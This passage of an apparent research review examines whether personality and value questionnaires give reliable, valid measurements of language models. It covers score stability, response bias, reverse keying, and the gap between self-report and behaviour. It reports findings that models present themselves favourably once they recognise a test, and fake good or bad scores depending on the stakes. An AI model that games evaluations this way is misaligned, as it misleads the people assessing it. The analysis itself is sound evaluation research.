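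Huang and colleagues call the scores reliable because their standard deviations were well below the 0.7 to 0.9 found among people. But those human figures measure how much people differ from one another, and the right comparison is with how much one person's score varies. With a retest correlation of 0.75, typical of the BFI-44, one person's score has a standard deviation of about 0.35 to 0.45 (the spread between people multiplied by √(1 − 0.75)). GPT-3.5's scores therefore varied across prompts about as much as a person's vary over a few weeks, which is still a respectable result.

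Whether personality scores are stable enough depends on the claim they are used to support. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports average Big Five Inventory scores over 20 runs for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5. All three scored between 1.96 and 2.11 for neuroticism, about a point below the human average of 3.04. A standard deviation of 0.3 or 0.4 between prompts would not change the conclusion that these models describe themselves as calmer than most people. But the models differed by at most 0.15 points in neuroticism, 0.11 in openness and 0.03 in agreeableness, so a tester who used a single prompt for each model could easily get a different ranking with another prompt.

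### Three published prompts

Gupta and colleagues tested whether three prompts from earlier personality studies gave the same scores. They gave the IPIP-NEO to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models at a temperature of 0.01, then repeated the test with the options or the scale reversed. For each model they made 30 comparisons, 15 between prompts and 15 intended to test the effect of order. The difference was statistically significant in 29 of the 30 comparisons for ChatGPT and in 19 to 26 for the Llama models.

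The differences were also large. ChatGPT's extraversion score was 4.57, 3.22 or 2.47, depending on the prompt. Its neuroticism score fell in the same order, from 4.27 to 3.20 to 2.52, and so did its scores on the other three traits. A change of personality would be unlikely to lower both extraversion and neuroticism by about two points, so the prompts more likely changed how the model used the rating scale.

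The results for one prompt support this. The prompt asked for a number from 1 to 5, with 1 meaning "agree" in one version and "disagree" in the other. If ChatGPT gave the same digits whatever they meant, its two scores for each trait would add up to 6, because reversing a five-point scale turns a rating x into 6 − x. The actual sums range from 5.9 to 6.2. The same pattern would appear if the ratings in one version had not been converted, so either way these scores are weak evidence about ChatGPT's personality.

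Two differences in method help explain why the two studies disagree. Gupta and colleagues asked one item per prompt instead of about 20, and they compared individual prompts instead of averages over hundreds of settings. Huang and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that Gupta and colleagues chose the most likely answer while their own study averaged. This explains little, because both studies set the temperature at or near 0, where a model nearly always gives its most likely answer.

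### PERSIST

The most detailed evidence for instability comes from PERSIST, a test framework by Tosato and colleagues, which collected more than two million responses. It uses the BFI-44 and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item test of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The main experiment presented the 71 items from both tests in 250 random orders. The model answered them one at a time at temperature 0, with its earlier answers still in the conversation. For another experiment, a Qwen3 model wrote 100 paraphrases of each item, and two of the researchers checked them.

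Tosato and colleagues report 25 open models in their abstract but list 29 models, including two closed Claude models, in their methods section. They used six of the 29 only in the experiment on reasoning, which leaves 23 for the main tests. Only four of the 23 have more than 50 billion parameters, and only one, Llama 3.1 405B, has more than 400 billion. The claim that "even 400B+ models" are unstable therefore rests on one model in the main experiment, plus two DeepSeek models that the researchers tested at a higher temperature.

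Larger models gave significantly steadier answers, but also more extreme ones, with higher agreeableness and lower psychopathy, for example. Tosato and colleagues point out that the steadiness could be a ceiling effect, because an item's standard deviation can reach 2 if its average is 3, but only 0.62 if its average is 4.9. Larger models may therefore be steadier partly because their average answers are closer to the end of the scale.

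### What a standard deviation of 0.3 means

An item has a standard deviation of 0.3 if, for example, the model answers 4 in 225 of the 250 orders and 5 in the other 25. Tosato and colleagues warn that answers two or three standard deviations from the average could appear as "sudden behavioral shifts". But three standard deviations are 0.9 points here, less than the one-point step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Some items must vary more than others, so a few larger jumps are possible, but the 0.3 figure is not evidence of them.

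The effect on a trait score depends on whether the items change together. If each of k items has a standard deviation s, and their changes correlate at r on average, the standard deviation of the trait score is

s × √[(1 + (k − 1)r) / k]

In the BFI-44, extraversion and neuroticism have eight items each, and agreeableness and conscientiousness have nine. If each item's score has a standard deviation (s) of 0.3, the standard deviation of an eight-item trait score is 0.11 if the items change independently, 0.16 if the correlation between their changes (r) is 0.2, and 0.30 if they all change together. With nine items, the values are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.30. Some correlation is likely, because an early answer can influence several later ones.

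Even the highest of these values is below a person's variation over a few weeks. The models' answers to single items also vary less than a person's. If people's answers to an item have a standard deviation of about 1 and correlate at about 0.6 over four weeks, one person's answers vary by roughly 0.6, twice the figure for the models. The comparison is rough because people's moods and circumstances change over four weeks, while a model's weights stay the same.

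### Why reasoning made answers less steady

Answers tended to vary more with reasoning, although Tosato and colleagues had expected reasoning to make them more stable. The GPT-OSS models' answers varied more at higher effort settings, and those of Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude varied more with reasoning than without. At the same time, certainty in the answer given rose for most of the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models.

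They attribute this to the model writing a different justification in each run and then answering in line with it. For the item "Is relaxed, handles stress well", a model without reasoning might answer 4 with 80% probability and 5 with 20% probability, which gives a standard deviation of 0.4. With reasoning, it might argue in half of the runs that software doesn't feel stress and answer 3, and argue in the other half that it always stays calm and answer 5. The standard deviation would then be 1, even though the model would be almost certain of its answer in each run.

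The explanation is plausible, but the published analysis does not compare the justifications. The researchers ran this experiment at a temperature of 0.6 because reasoning models work poorly at 0. A long justification involves hundreds of random draws, while a bare digit involves only one, so some of the extra variation is sampling noise rather than sensitivity to the order of the items. Repeating each order several times would separate the two. In *Effects of personality steering*, temperature and reasoning effort changed the spread of the scores but hardly moved the averages, so these settings matter less to a tester who averages many runs.

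### Earlier answers in the conversation

At temperature 0, the order of the items can matter only if the prompt includes the model's earlier answers. To measure the influence of those answers, Tosato and colleagues gave models the paraphrased items with and without the conversation history. With the history, the four largest models answered more consistently, while the 19 smaller ones answered much less consistently.

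The difference between large and small models is less certain than the reported p-values (below 0.001) suggest. With only four models, the test the researchers used cannot give a p-value below 0.125, so they must have counted individual questions as independent observations. The four models also come from only two families, Llama and Qwen. The correlation between size and the effect of history across all 23 models (−0.51, p = 0.013) is better evidence.

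Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, studied the same question with seven models and a 120-item inventory. They ran each test three times, each time with a different version of the prompt, and measured consistency in four ways. Two of the measures are new and compare the overall pattern of the answers and of the trait scores. The table shows the simplest measure, the share of items that received the same score all three times, first without history and then with it.

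| Model | Item paraphrased | Option order changed | Instruction changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 72% → 60% | 12% → 59% | 26% → 21% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 54% → 85% | 45% → 91% | 53% → 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58% → 65% | 37% → 41% | 46% → 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 28% → 65% | 24% → 43% | 26% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% → 51% | 8% → 26% | 39% → 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% → 73% | 33% → 36% | 13% → 77% |
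| Llama 3.1 405B | 54% → 63% | 54% → 67% | 43% → 43% |

Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the prompt usually raised agreement, most clearly when the options changed order. Sandhan and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which a model treats the earlier questions and answers as examples to follow. They tested how closely the models followed these examples by replacing all the earlier answers with option C, the neutral one. The models had originally chosen C for two or three of the 120 items. With the replaced answers, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose only C, while the two GPT models chose it 30 to 35 times.

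This suggests why including earlier answers in the prompt can have opposite effects. A model that can combine the new question with its earlier answers will use them to stay consistent, while one that mostly copies the pattern will repeat an accidental answer through the rest of the questionnaire, which may differ in the next run. The results on question order fit this explanation. Sandhan and colleagues presented the items in random order, grouped by trait, and in rotation through the five traits. The profiles of the GPT models stayed about the same, but those of Gemini and the small Llama model shifted substantially, especially when the items were grouped by trait.

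GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo had clearly different personality profiles with and without conversation history, so a tester would get two different descriptions of the same model, each fairly consistent. The scores with history agree more closely, but that does not make them more accurate.

### Paraphrases and items written for models

For the four large models in PERSIST, paraphrasing the items caused more variation than reordering them. Some of this variation may come from differences in meaning between the paraphrases rather than from instability. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), which reuses the PERSIST paraphrases, lists "Has a lot to say" and "Is often chatting" as versions of "Is talkative". A quiet person may have a lot to say without often chatting, so a model could reasonably rate those two statements differently.

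Tosato and colleagues also rewrote both questionnaires for language models, in case the instability came from asking the models about human experiences. For instance, they changed "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". Answers to the new items were not significantly more stable (p = 0.286), and the models' confidence in those answers was lower.

One reason may be that the rewriting did not remove the likely causes of variation. The model still had to choose a number for a statement with no correct answer, and it could still see its earlier answers. Also, 15 of the 71 items are identical in both versions, including "People who mess with me always regret it". The experiment makes it less likely that human-specific content is the main cause, but it does not rule out that better items would help.

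### More items, more desirable answers

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues changed only the number of items in each prompt. They divided a 100-item Big Five questionnaire into batches of one to 20 items and began a new conversation for each batch. As the batches grew, GPT-4's answers moved towards what most people consider desirable. Its conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 with one item per prompt to 4.20 with 20, while its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average change over the five traits was 0.82 points, or 1.2 standard deviations of human scores.

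All the models tested showed the effect to some degree. Increasing the number of items from one to ten changed scores by 0.98 human standard deviations for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference. Reversing all the items so that agreement indicated a low level of the trait roughly halved the effect, so a tendency to agree can explain only part of it.

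Salecha and colleagues think the models recognise a personality test and present themselves favourably. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey had about the same effect as showing it five items at once, even when the prompt contained only one. But when GPT-4 saw one item at a time, its scores were mostly close to 3, the middle of the scale. A model that avoided describing itself until the context made clear that a description was wanted would produce a similar shift.

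Cronbach's alpha was above 0.8 for every trait in this study, although the scores could move by more than a human standard deviation. The result also makes it hard to compare scores across studies, because the number of items shown to the models varied. Huang and colleagues never used fewer than 17 items, so they could not have detected the change between one item and several.

| Study | Items in view | What varied | Statistic |
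|---|---|---|---|
| Serapio-García and colleagues | One | Self-description, introduction, answer format | Cronbach's alpha and related coefficients |
| Huang and colleagues | 17 to 27 | Instruction, paraphrase, language, option labels, option order | Standard deviation of trait scores |
| Gupta and colleagues | One | Instruction, option order or scale direction | Significance tests on item scores |
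| Tosato and colleagues | One, usually with all earlier ones | Item order, paraphrase, persona, reasoning, history | Standard deviation of single items |
| Sandhan and colleagues | One, with or without all earlier ones | Temperature, instruction, paraphrase, option wording and order | Four measures, including the share of identical answers and two new measures of similar patterns |
| Salecha and colleagues | One to 20 | Number of items | Difference between trait averages |

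### Situations described in the prompt

Some prompts change the question itself. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) told models that they were in one of six places, such as a bar or an office, or had just been through one of six life events, such as a divorce. The models then took a 60-item Big Five inventory with a maximum score of 60 per trait. In neutral conditions, the scores hardly varied over five runs. When GPT-4o-mini was told it had just divorced, its extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6, an average of nearly one step per item on the five-point scale.

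The prompt included an instruction to take the situation into account, so this kind of change is more like playing a persona than a failure of reliability. Huang and colleagues found little change when GPT-3.5 wrote a sad or happy story before the test, perhaps because the model had no indication that the story was about itself.

Yu and colleagues also tested AutoGen, a software framework for building agents, running on GPT-4o-mini. In several places AutoGen's conscientiousness score fell by almost 20 points, while GPT-4o-mini's score typically fell by about two when the model was tested alone. The framework's instructions and procedures probably caused most of that difference, so a model's score may not apply to a product built on it.

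The comparisons between models are less dependable, because the paper's text and its table of average effects seem to conflict. According to the text, Claude Sonnet 4's conscientiousness and agreeableness each fell by more than 12 points after a divorce. But the table lists Claude's average effect for divorce as only 0.071, its lowest for any event and far below GPT-4o-mini's 1.462.

### Whether models lack the "architectural foundations"

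PERSIST gives good evidence that a model's answers depend on the items before them and on the wording. Its claim that architecture causes this instability goes further than the data. Supporting that claim would require comparing different architectures or showing that no kind of training can make the answers steadier, and Tosato and colleagues did neither.

Several of their own results point the other way. Answers became steadier with size within the same broad type of architecture, and conversation history steadied the large models further. Prompts that told the model to be a teacher or a Buddhist monk reduced the variation without changing the model at all. (The abstract adds that "misaligned" personas increased it, but this was significant only for the persona with schizophrenia, not for the antisocial one.)

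Training also affects how consistent the scores are. Serapio-García and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM 62B gave reliable scores, while PaLM 62B, which has the same architecture, did not. *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to express a personality had standard deviations about 15% to 33% lower than the same models without that training. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that most models' average Big Five profiles stayed nearly the same whether the researchers varied a grid of parameters or the persona.

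The models' architecture may still limit how consistent their answers can be. Their answers should depend somewhat on earlier items, since those items are part of the input. But people's answers also depend on context, and PERSIST did not give people the same 250 item orders or 100 paraphrases. Without that comparison or a stated threshold for too much variation, a standard deviation of 0.3 cannot show that models lack the foundations for consistency.

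## Whether a stable personality score reflects a trait

A model that answers 4 to every item of a personality inventory gets a perfectly repeatable profile, although its answers don't depend on the items. This is an extreme case of response bias. In people, the best-known form is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with any statement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for its size.

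Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) argue in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* that response bias causes most of the differences between models' scores on such tests. If they are right, a stable score may show only that a model uses the rating scale consistently.

### How reverse-keyed items reveal the bias

Meyer and colleagues describe the answer x that a respondent gives to one item as

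x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, b is the response bias and ε is random noise. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item, for which agreement indicates a high level of the trait, and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. A strong trait therefore raises the ratings of forward-keyed items and lowers those of reverse-keyed items, while a bias moves both in the same direction. Over many items the noise averages out, which leaves

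forward average F = θ + b

reverse average R = 2m − θ + b

Solving these two equations gives an estimate of each component:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model's answers on a 1-to-5 scale average 4.2 for forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.4 for reverse-keyed ones. It agrees that it strikes up conversations with strangers, and agrees a little less strongly that it would rather stay home than go to a party. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2 = 3.4, and its bias toward agreeing is (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = 0.8.

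A tester who used only the forward-keyed items would report a score of 4.2 and call the model extraverted. Using only the reverse-keyed items, recoded so that a high score means extraversion, would give 6 − 3.4 = 2.6, which is slightly introverted. Each score could be the same in every run. The 1.6-point gap between them is twice the bias. With equal numbers of forward and reverse items, the bias cancels and the score is 3.4. If only two items in ten are reverse-keyed, the score is still too high, at 3.88.

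The bias in the invented example is only slightly larger than some measured in real models. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) used a 50-item inventory to measure the gap between the average score on forward items and the average recoded score on reverse items. The gap was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, equivalent to biases of 0.3 and 0.75. Among about a million people who took the same test online, the average gap was close to zero, but 11% had a larger gap than GPT-4.

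The method assumes that the model understands the reverse-keyed items. If a model overlooked the "not" in "I do not enjoy parties", it would give similar ratings to that item and "I enjoy parties", and the formula would count the mistake as bias. Meyer and colleagues checked this by leaving out the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation, and their results hardly changed.

The preference for desirable answers that Salecha and colleagues found can also distort the trait estimate. A model with this preference will agree with "I am considerate" and disagree with "I start quarrels". High agreeableness would produce the same answers, so reverse keying does not remove the distortion.

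### How much of the difference between models is bias

The same two averages show whether respondents differ mainly in the trait or in the bias. If they differ mainly in the trait, those who agree more with the forward-keyed items agree less with the reverse-keyed ones, and the correlation ρ between the two averages is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, ρ is positive. When trait and bias are independent and there are enough items to ignore the noise,

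ρ = (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²)

where σ_b² and σ_θ² are the variances of bias and trait across respondents. Rearranging gives the share of the variance that is due to bias:

σ_b² / (σ_θ² + σ_b²) = (1 + ρ)/2

Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO-300 to 56 instruction-tuned models (46 open and 10 proprietary) and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. They counted each model as one respondent and presented each item in a new conversation at temperature 0. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, so bias accounted for 9% of the variance among people and 84% among models. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the variance among people and 81–90% among models.

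Five models each answered every item with the same number. Without them, the correlations fall to between 0.55 and 0.74, which still puts the share at 78% to 87%. Some models are biased towards agreement and others towards disagreement, so Meyer and colleagues doubt that sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, is the cause.

Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones, and the relationship between size and bias was not significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models, which included three versions of GPT-5.4 and three Claude models, were less biased than the open ones. Their typical bias matched the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large for openness and extraversion. The correlation between their forward and reverse averages was weaker than among the open models but still positive. Ten models are too few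 to give a reliable estimate for proprietary models in general.

### Why one-sided questionnaires look consistent

The study also included 24 instruments that measure risk preference, and compared the models' answers with those of 1,507 people. Some are questionnaires and others are tasks, such as choosing between two lotteries. A task can also have reverse-keyed items, if the risky option is labeled B in some problems and A in others. A model that simply prefers B will then look adventurous in half of the problems and cautious in the rest.

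Across all 29 instruments, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and the average correlation between items was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. On instruments with almost no reverse-keyed items, models' answers had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85 to 0.96, which most researchers would accept as good evidence of a coherent scale. On balanced instruments, this consistency disappeared, and alpha was −0.52 on one task.

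The response model explains this pattern. After recoding, two items with the same keying have a covariance of σ_θ² + σ_b², because they share both the trait and the bias, while two items with opposite keying have a covariance of σ_θ² − σ_b². On a one-sided scale, the bias therefore makes all the items appear to measure the same thing. On a balanced scale, it raises the correlation between items with the same keying and lowers it between items with opposite keying. Slightly more than half of the pairs have opposite keying (25 of 45 on a ten-item scale), so alpha can fall below zero when there is little trait variance.

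The pattern held in ten versions of the experiment, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95. The versions differed in whether models saw earlier items, how the researchers read the answers, and the order of the options. Reversing the order for every item doesn't solve the problem, because the scale is still one-sided. A high alpha for a language model therefore means little unless the paper also states how many items are reverse-keyed.

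### Whether there is any trait variation to find

These results all concern differences between models, so a share of 85% means that bias accounts for 85% of the variance between models, not 85% of any one model's score. The share can be high because models' biases vary a lot or because their traits vary little. Suppose that people's trait levels have a standard deviation of 0.6 and their biases one of 0.2. Bias then accounts for 0.04/0.40 = 10% of the variance. If models had the same spread of biases but a trait standard deviation of only 0.1, the share would be 0.04/0.05 = 80%. Companies train their models on similar text and towards a similar ideal of a helpful assistant, so the models' traits may well be this alike. In that case, every model could be agreeable in a stable and meaningful way, and the share of variance due to bias would still be high.

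The data partly support both explanations. When Meyer and colleagues plotted trait against bias, the models varied little along the trait axis compared with people. But the open models' biases were also larger than most people's, which a lack of trait variation cannot explain. The lack of trait variation probably matters more for the proprietary models, whose biases on two traits were no larger than the median person's.

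The models' estimates clustered close to the midpoint on all five traits, which suggests that many of the models hardly responded to the content of the items. If training had given them all the same strong personality, their estimates should have been far from the midpoint, for example at high agreeableness. Model size may partly explain the result, since half of the models had at most 7.5 billion parameters. The procedure may also have contributed, because Salecha and colleagues found that even GPT-4's scores were mostly close to 3 when it was given one item at a time.

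Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked models for advice in about 2,300 everyday dilemmas with two courses of action. Even where people were evenly divided, ten models from different families agreed with one another at least 83% of the time. *Measure what Matters* (2025) likewise cites studies in which models' scores varied little across personality factors.

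But models do differ in other ways, despite similar training. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting or how moral each word is. They separated the variance into agreement among all the models, each model's general bias, random noise, and each model's distinctive ratings of particular words. The last component accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, and for 34% in ratings of whether words are masculine or feminine. A model's deviations on one scale were also easier to predict from its own deviations on other scales than from other models' deviations. But these differences in word ratings are not personality traits, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether they predict behaviour.

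Meyer and colleagues come closest to studying single models when they compare each model's profile on forward-keyed items with its profile on reverse-keyed items. On their index of bias, the open models averaged 0.48 and the proprietary models 0.23, compared with 0.09 for the average person. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because averaging across people lets some individuals' tendency to agree offset others' tendency to disagree.

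A bias also changes the level of a profile more than its shape. If the model in the example has a trait level of 3.4 for extraversion and 2.4 for neuroticism, with a bias of 0.8 on both, the forward-keyed items give 4.2 and 3.2 and the reverse-keyed ones give 2.6 and 1.6, so extraversion is one point higher in both cases. The order can change if the bias differs between traits or if one scale has more reverse-keyed items than another. A fairer test of whether a single model has a stable profile would be to split a balanced inventory into two balanced halves and check whether the model's five traits rank in the same order in both.

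The paper's conclusion that the profiles are not properties of the models is therefore too broad. Its supplementary analysis found that a model's bias is stable within a questionnaire, so the bias is a property of the model, though not the trait the questionnaire is meant to measure. The data are good evidence that published differences between models on these tests are mostly not differences in personality. Whether a given model has a personality remains open, and Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models lack any dispositions.

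### Whether the five factors reappear

Researchers identified the Big Five traits through factor analysis, a method that finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. In human data, the items of the BFI-2 form five such groups, one for each trait. If a model's answers group differently, its total score on the "extraversion" items may not measure a single trait.

Factor analysis needs respondents who differ, so Sühr and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each answer as 100 personas. Without personas, the answers varied too little to analyse. With them, no model's answers formed the five groups, and only GPT-4's showed some separation between forward- and reverse-keyed items. *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024) also failed to recover the structure. Items were linked more weakly to their own trait than in human data, and the traits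 overlapped more, as would be expected if a general response style influenced all the answers.

The personas may partly explain this. A description such as "I love to hike" probably won't change a model's neuroticism score much, so five separate dimensions might not appear even if the model had learned all of them. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (2024) found a structure similar to the Big Five in models' descriptions of personality, with five factors explaining 74.3% of the variance. Models seem to have learned how people use words for personality, but their questionnaire answers don't have the same structure.

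### The case for valid scores

The best evidence in favour of personality scores comes from Serapio-García and colleagues, who tested validity in three ways with 1,250 simulated respondents per model. One was convergent validity, the agreement between two tests of the same trait. Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o both had an average correlation of 0.90 between the IPIP-NEO and the BFI-44.

Discriminant validity means that tests of different traits correlate much less than tests of the same trait. The researchers required the correlation for the same trait to exceed those for different traits by at least 0.40 on average. Five of the 18 models met this standard, including Flan-PaLM 540B (0.51) and GPT-4o (0.48). This check matters most of the three here because a general tendency to agree with test items would tend to raise the correlations between different traits too. Such bias alone is therefore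 unlikely to explain these five models' scores.

To test criterion validity, the researchers compared the scores with results from 11 other questionnaires. Conscientious people tend to value achievement and conformity, and in Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness had correlations of 0.74 and 0.73 with these values. Models without instruction tuning failed most of these checks. The researchers also used adjectives such as "talkative" or "silent" in prompts to set a trait to one of nine levels. For 11 of the 12 models tested, the scores followed the intended levels closely, with average rank correlations of at least 0.80. The assigned personality also influenced the social media posts the models wrote.

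These findings are compatible with those of Meyer and colleagues, because Serapio-García and colleagues studied differences between characters that one model played, while Meyer and colleagues studied differences between models that played no character. A capable model can evidently follow the same character description on two questionnaires, but this does not show that its score without a persona describes how it behaves.

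Models can also give coherent answers across questionnaires more easily than they can behave coherently. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, found that in instruction-tuned models, self-regulation scores rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism, much as in people. But a model that always gave the more flattering answer would show the same pattern.

### Whether self-report predicts behaviour

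Personality scores predict single behaviours only weakly in people too, so these results should not be judged by too high a standard. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* puts typical correlations between a broad trait and a specific behaviour at no more than about 0.20.

Han and colleagues gave 12 models a Big Five inventory, a self-regulation questionnaire and tasks that measured risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were significant. Of these, 52% were in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Giving the models an agreeable persona greatly increased their reported agreeableness but had no significant effect on their sycophancy.

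The first of these results is weaker than it looks. Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, so a model's trait scores could vary only between system prompts, temperatures and repeated runs. Much of that variation is noise, which can't predict anything. The persona result does not have this problem, since the persona clearly changed the scores.

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether models' answers to more specific questions would match their behaviour better. For example, they asked a model whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in the card game that followed, rather than whether it was cautious in general. They tested 11 models under 54 conditions each and correlated the answers with behaviour, first within one conversation and then across separate ones.

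| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Kocielnik and colleagues pooled all their specific measures for the first three tasks and found a correlation with behaviour of 0.40 within one conversation, similar to that between intentions and behaviour in people. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same tasks. The 0.40 figure excludes the stereotyping task, where models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers. Including that task lowers the correlation to 0.25.

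The sycophancy result shows why the questionnaire and the behavioural test should take place in separate conversations. The models' self-reports were fairly similar in both settings (r = 0.59), but their behaviour was unrelated between the two (r = −0.02). The questionnaire had influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Over all the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across conversations.

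Questionnaires also fail to predict how models reply to ordinary requests. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song and colleagues calculated how likely eight open models were to give certain replies to real users' questions. Earlier data from human raters linked each reply to particular traits. The 44-item and 10-item versions of the Big Five Inventory ranked a model's five traits similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. The ranking based on the model's replies had an average correlation of only 0.26 with the 44-item version and 0.11 with the 10-item version. A correlation over five traits is very imprecise for any one model, so only the averages deserve much weight. People's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with, so the low correlations for models don't simply mean that the replies are unrelated to personality.

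Song and colleagues suggest that models identify what a questionnaire item is about and give the answer a well-behaved assistant would give. When the researchers reworded the items to make the trait less obvious, the models answered items about the same trait less consistently. Similarly, Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models often agreed that people should think before acting, but then recommended the impulsive option in dilemmas.

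### Sexism, racism and morality scales

A gap between answers and behaviour matters more when the test concerns harm. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values. Most models were about as consistent as people when the researchers rephrased the items. Reversing the answer options made the models much less consistent, and only 19% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers on the sexism scale stayed the same.

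The scales correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Sexism correlated with racism at 0.47, and respect for authority correlated with benevolent sexism (a protective but condescending view of women) at 0.43. Concern for fairness correlated negatively with hostile sexism, at −0.37. A general tendency to agree could produce the two positive correlations but not the negative one. But with 17 models, a correlation must be about 0.48 to be significant at the 5% level, so any of the three could be due to chance.

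Jung and colleagues then compared the scores with behaviour. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white house-hunters, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. Their behaviour correlated weakly or negatively with their scores on the matching questionnaire. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but described female candidates with many words such as "warm" and "generous", which can count against women in hiring. Within model families, larger models tended to score lower on racism but make more unequal housing recommendations.

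One explanation is that a blunt statement about women or Black people triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not. There are again too few models to show that the true correlations are negative, and each scale had only one matching task. But nobody has shown that a low score is evidence that a model is safe.

### Questionnaires written for models

Human inventories ask about parties and housework, so a poor match between a model's scores and its behaviour might only mean that the questions don't suit a chatbot. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras wrote 300 items about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. About half of the directly worded items were reverse-keyed. He gave each item to 25 models 30 times and found five factors: responsiveness, deference,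 guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The same factors appeared in both halves of the data, and alpha was at least 0.93 for each.

Contreras collected 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts to see whether the scores described behaviour. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of the replies, and three language models rated them all. The human and machine ratings correlated at 0.51 on average, so the tested models differed in ways that observers could recognise. The tested models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

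Unreliable human ratings only partly explain the low correlations between models' self-reports and people's ratings, because the correlations could still have reached 0.55 or more. The mismatch is clearest for guardedness, where people's ratings were most reliable but correlated with self-report at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40, but its interval includes zero, and self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

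Scenarios are another way to adapt a test to models, but changing the format can change the result. Contreras also wrote scenario items for the same behaviours, and the models' ranking on these was unrelated to their ranking on the direct statements (average correlation of −0.07).

Models can also adjust their answers to the situation on scenario tests. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) used TRAIT, the collection of scenarios written for models, to measure Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy in seven models. When the prompt presented the test as part of a job application or a court assessment, most scores fell if a good impression would help and rose if a bad one would. The changes were larger for the job application than for the court assessment, and smaller and less regular for psychopathy than for the other two traits. A tester who always used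 the job application prompt could get very stable scores, but those scores would describe how the model answers as an applicant.

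## Cultural value surveys

To test language models' cultural values, researchers most often adapt Hofstede's Values Survey Module and the Inglehart–Welzel map. Both use the average answers of many people in each country, so a single model's score is hard to interpret even if it is perfectly repeatable.

### How answers become Hofstede's indices

Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) has 24 content questions with five answer options each, plus six questions about the respondent. Each of its six indices uses four of the content questions. Gerlach and Eriksson's *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (2021) summarises what the indices measure. Power distance is how far the less powerful members of a society accept and expect inequality. Individualism is a preference for looking after oneself and one's immediate family, and masculinity is a preference for achievement and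 material reward. Uncertainty avoidance is discomfort with uncertain situations, long-term orientation is thrift and effort for the future, and indulgence is freedom to enjoy life.

Luther and Brown quote the formulas from Hofstede's manual. The one for power distance is

power distance = 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C

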